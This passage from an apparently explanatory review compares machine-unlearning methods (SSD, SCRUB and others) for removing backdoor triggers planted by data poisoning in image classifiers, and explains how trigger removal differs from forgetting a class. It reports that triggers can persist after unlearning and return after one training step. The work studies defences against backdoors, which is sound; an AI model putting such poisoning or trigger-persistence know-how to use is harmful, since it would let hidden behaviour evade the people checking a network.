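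SSD's results depended much less on how much of the poisoned data was known, which agrees with the earlier benchmark. But its low attack rates on MNIST are not a success, because the network also misclassified most ordinary digits. A network that rarely outputs class zero for any image would have a low attack rate even if it had not specifically forgotten the trigger.

Poor settings probably explain part of this damage. The experimenters tuned each method once, on one network with the white square trigger and full knowledge of the poison, and used the same settings in every test. Goel and colleagues had repeated the search for each share of the poison identified. SSD settings chosen on one network may also work poorly on others.

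A trigger can also remain in the network when the attack rate is low. *Forgetting by Rewriting* shows this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using methods other than SSD and SCRUB. With 10% of the poisoned images known, an edit to the last layer cut the noise trigger's success rate from 99.9% to 7.8%. One training step on 120 clean and eight poisoned images raised the rate back to 100%, while the same step on a clean network gave a rate of only about 1%. SSD may also leave some of the trigger behind, since it tends to change the later layers most, but these experiments didn't include it.

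Another approach is to use the known poisoned images to find the rest. In the same ResNet-18 experiments, a search for images with similar internal features found 97% of the undiscovered images with the white square. Removing them and retraining cut the attack rate from 94.6% to 1.0%. A similar search could also give SCRUB the nearly complete forget set it needs. But about four in ten of the images the search flagged were clean, and nobody has tested how SCRUB would handle a forget set with that many clean images.

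### How an ordinary class differs from corrupted data

An owner who wants a network to forget rockets can usually find every rocket image in the training data by its label. SCRUB's failure with undiscovered poison is therefore weak evidence of how it performs on a cleanly labelled class. The failure is relevant when examples of the class are hidden in the retain set, such as a person's face in the background of other people's photographs. Those photographs would not be labelled with that person's name, so the effect should be weaker than with a trigger.

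SSD's success at removing triggers is also a poor guide to how well it will forget a class. Schoepf and colleagues count class forgetting, like trigger removal, as a task with high regularity, because images of one class have a lot in common. But SSD also needs the forgotten images to differ from everything else. A trigger meets this condition because a few white pixels in a corner have little to do with recognising cats or trucks. In this respect, a class that closely resembles others, such as "baby", is more like interclass confusion than like a trigger.

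Trigger removal also has a different goal from class forgetting. After a trigger is removed, the network must still recognise a truck and label it correctly, but it should no longer give the correct label for images of a forgotten class. SSD can't make the network learn anything new, which is a smaller handicap in class forgetting because the network doesn't have to learn a new distinction.
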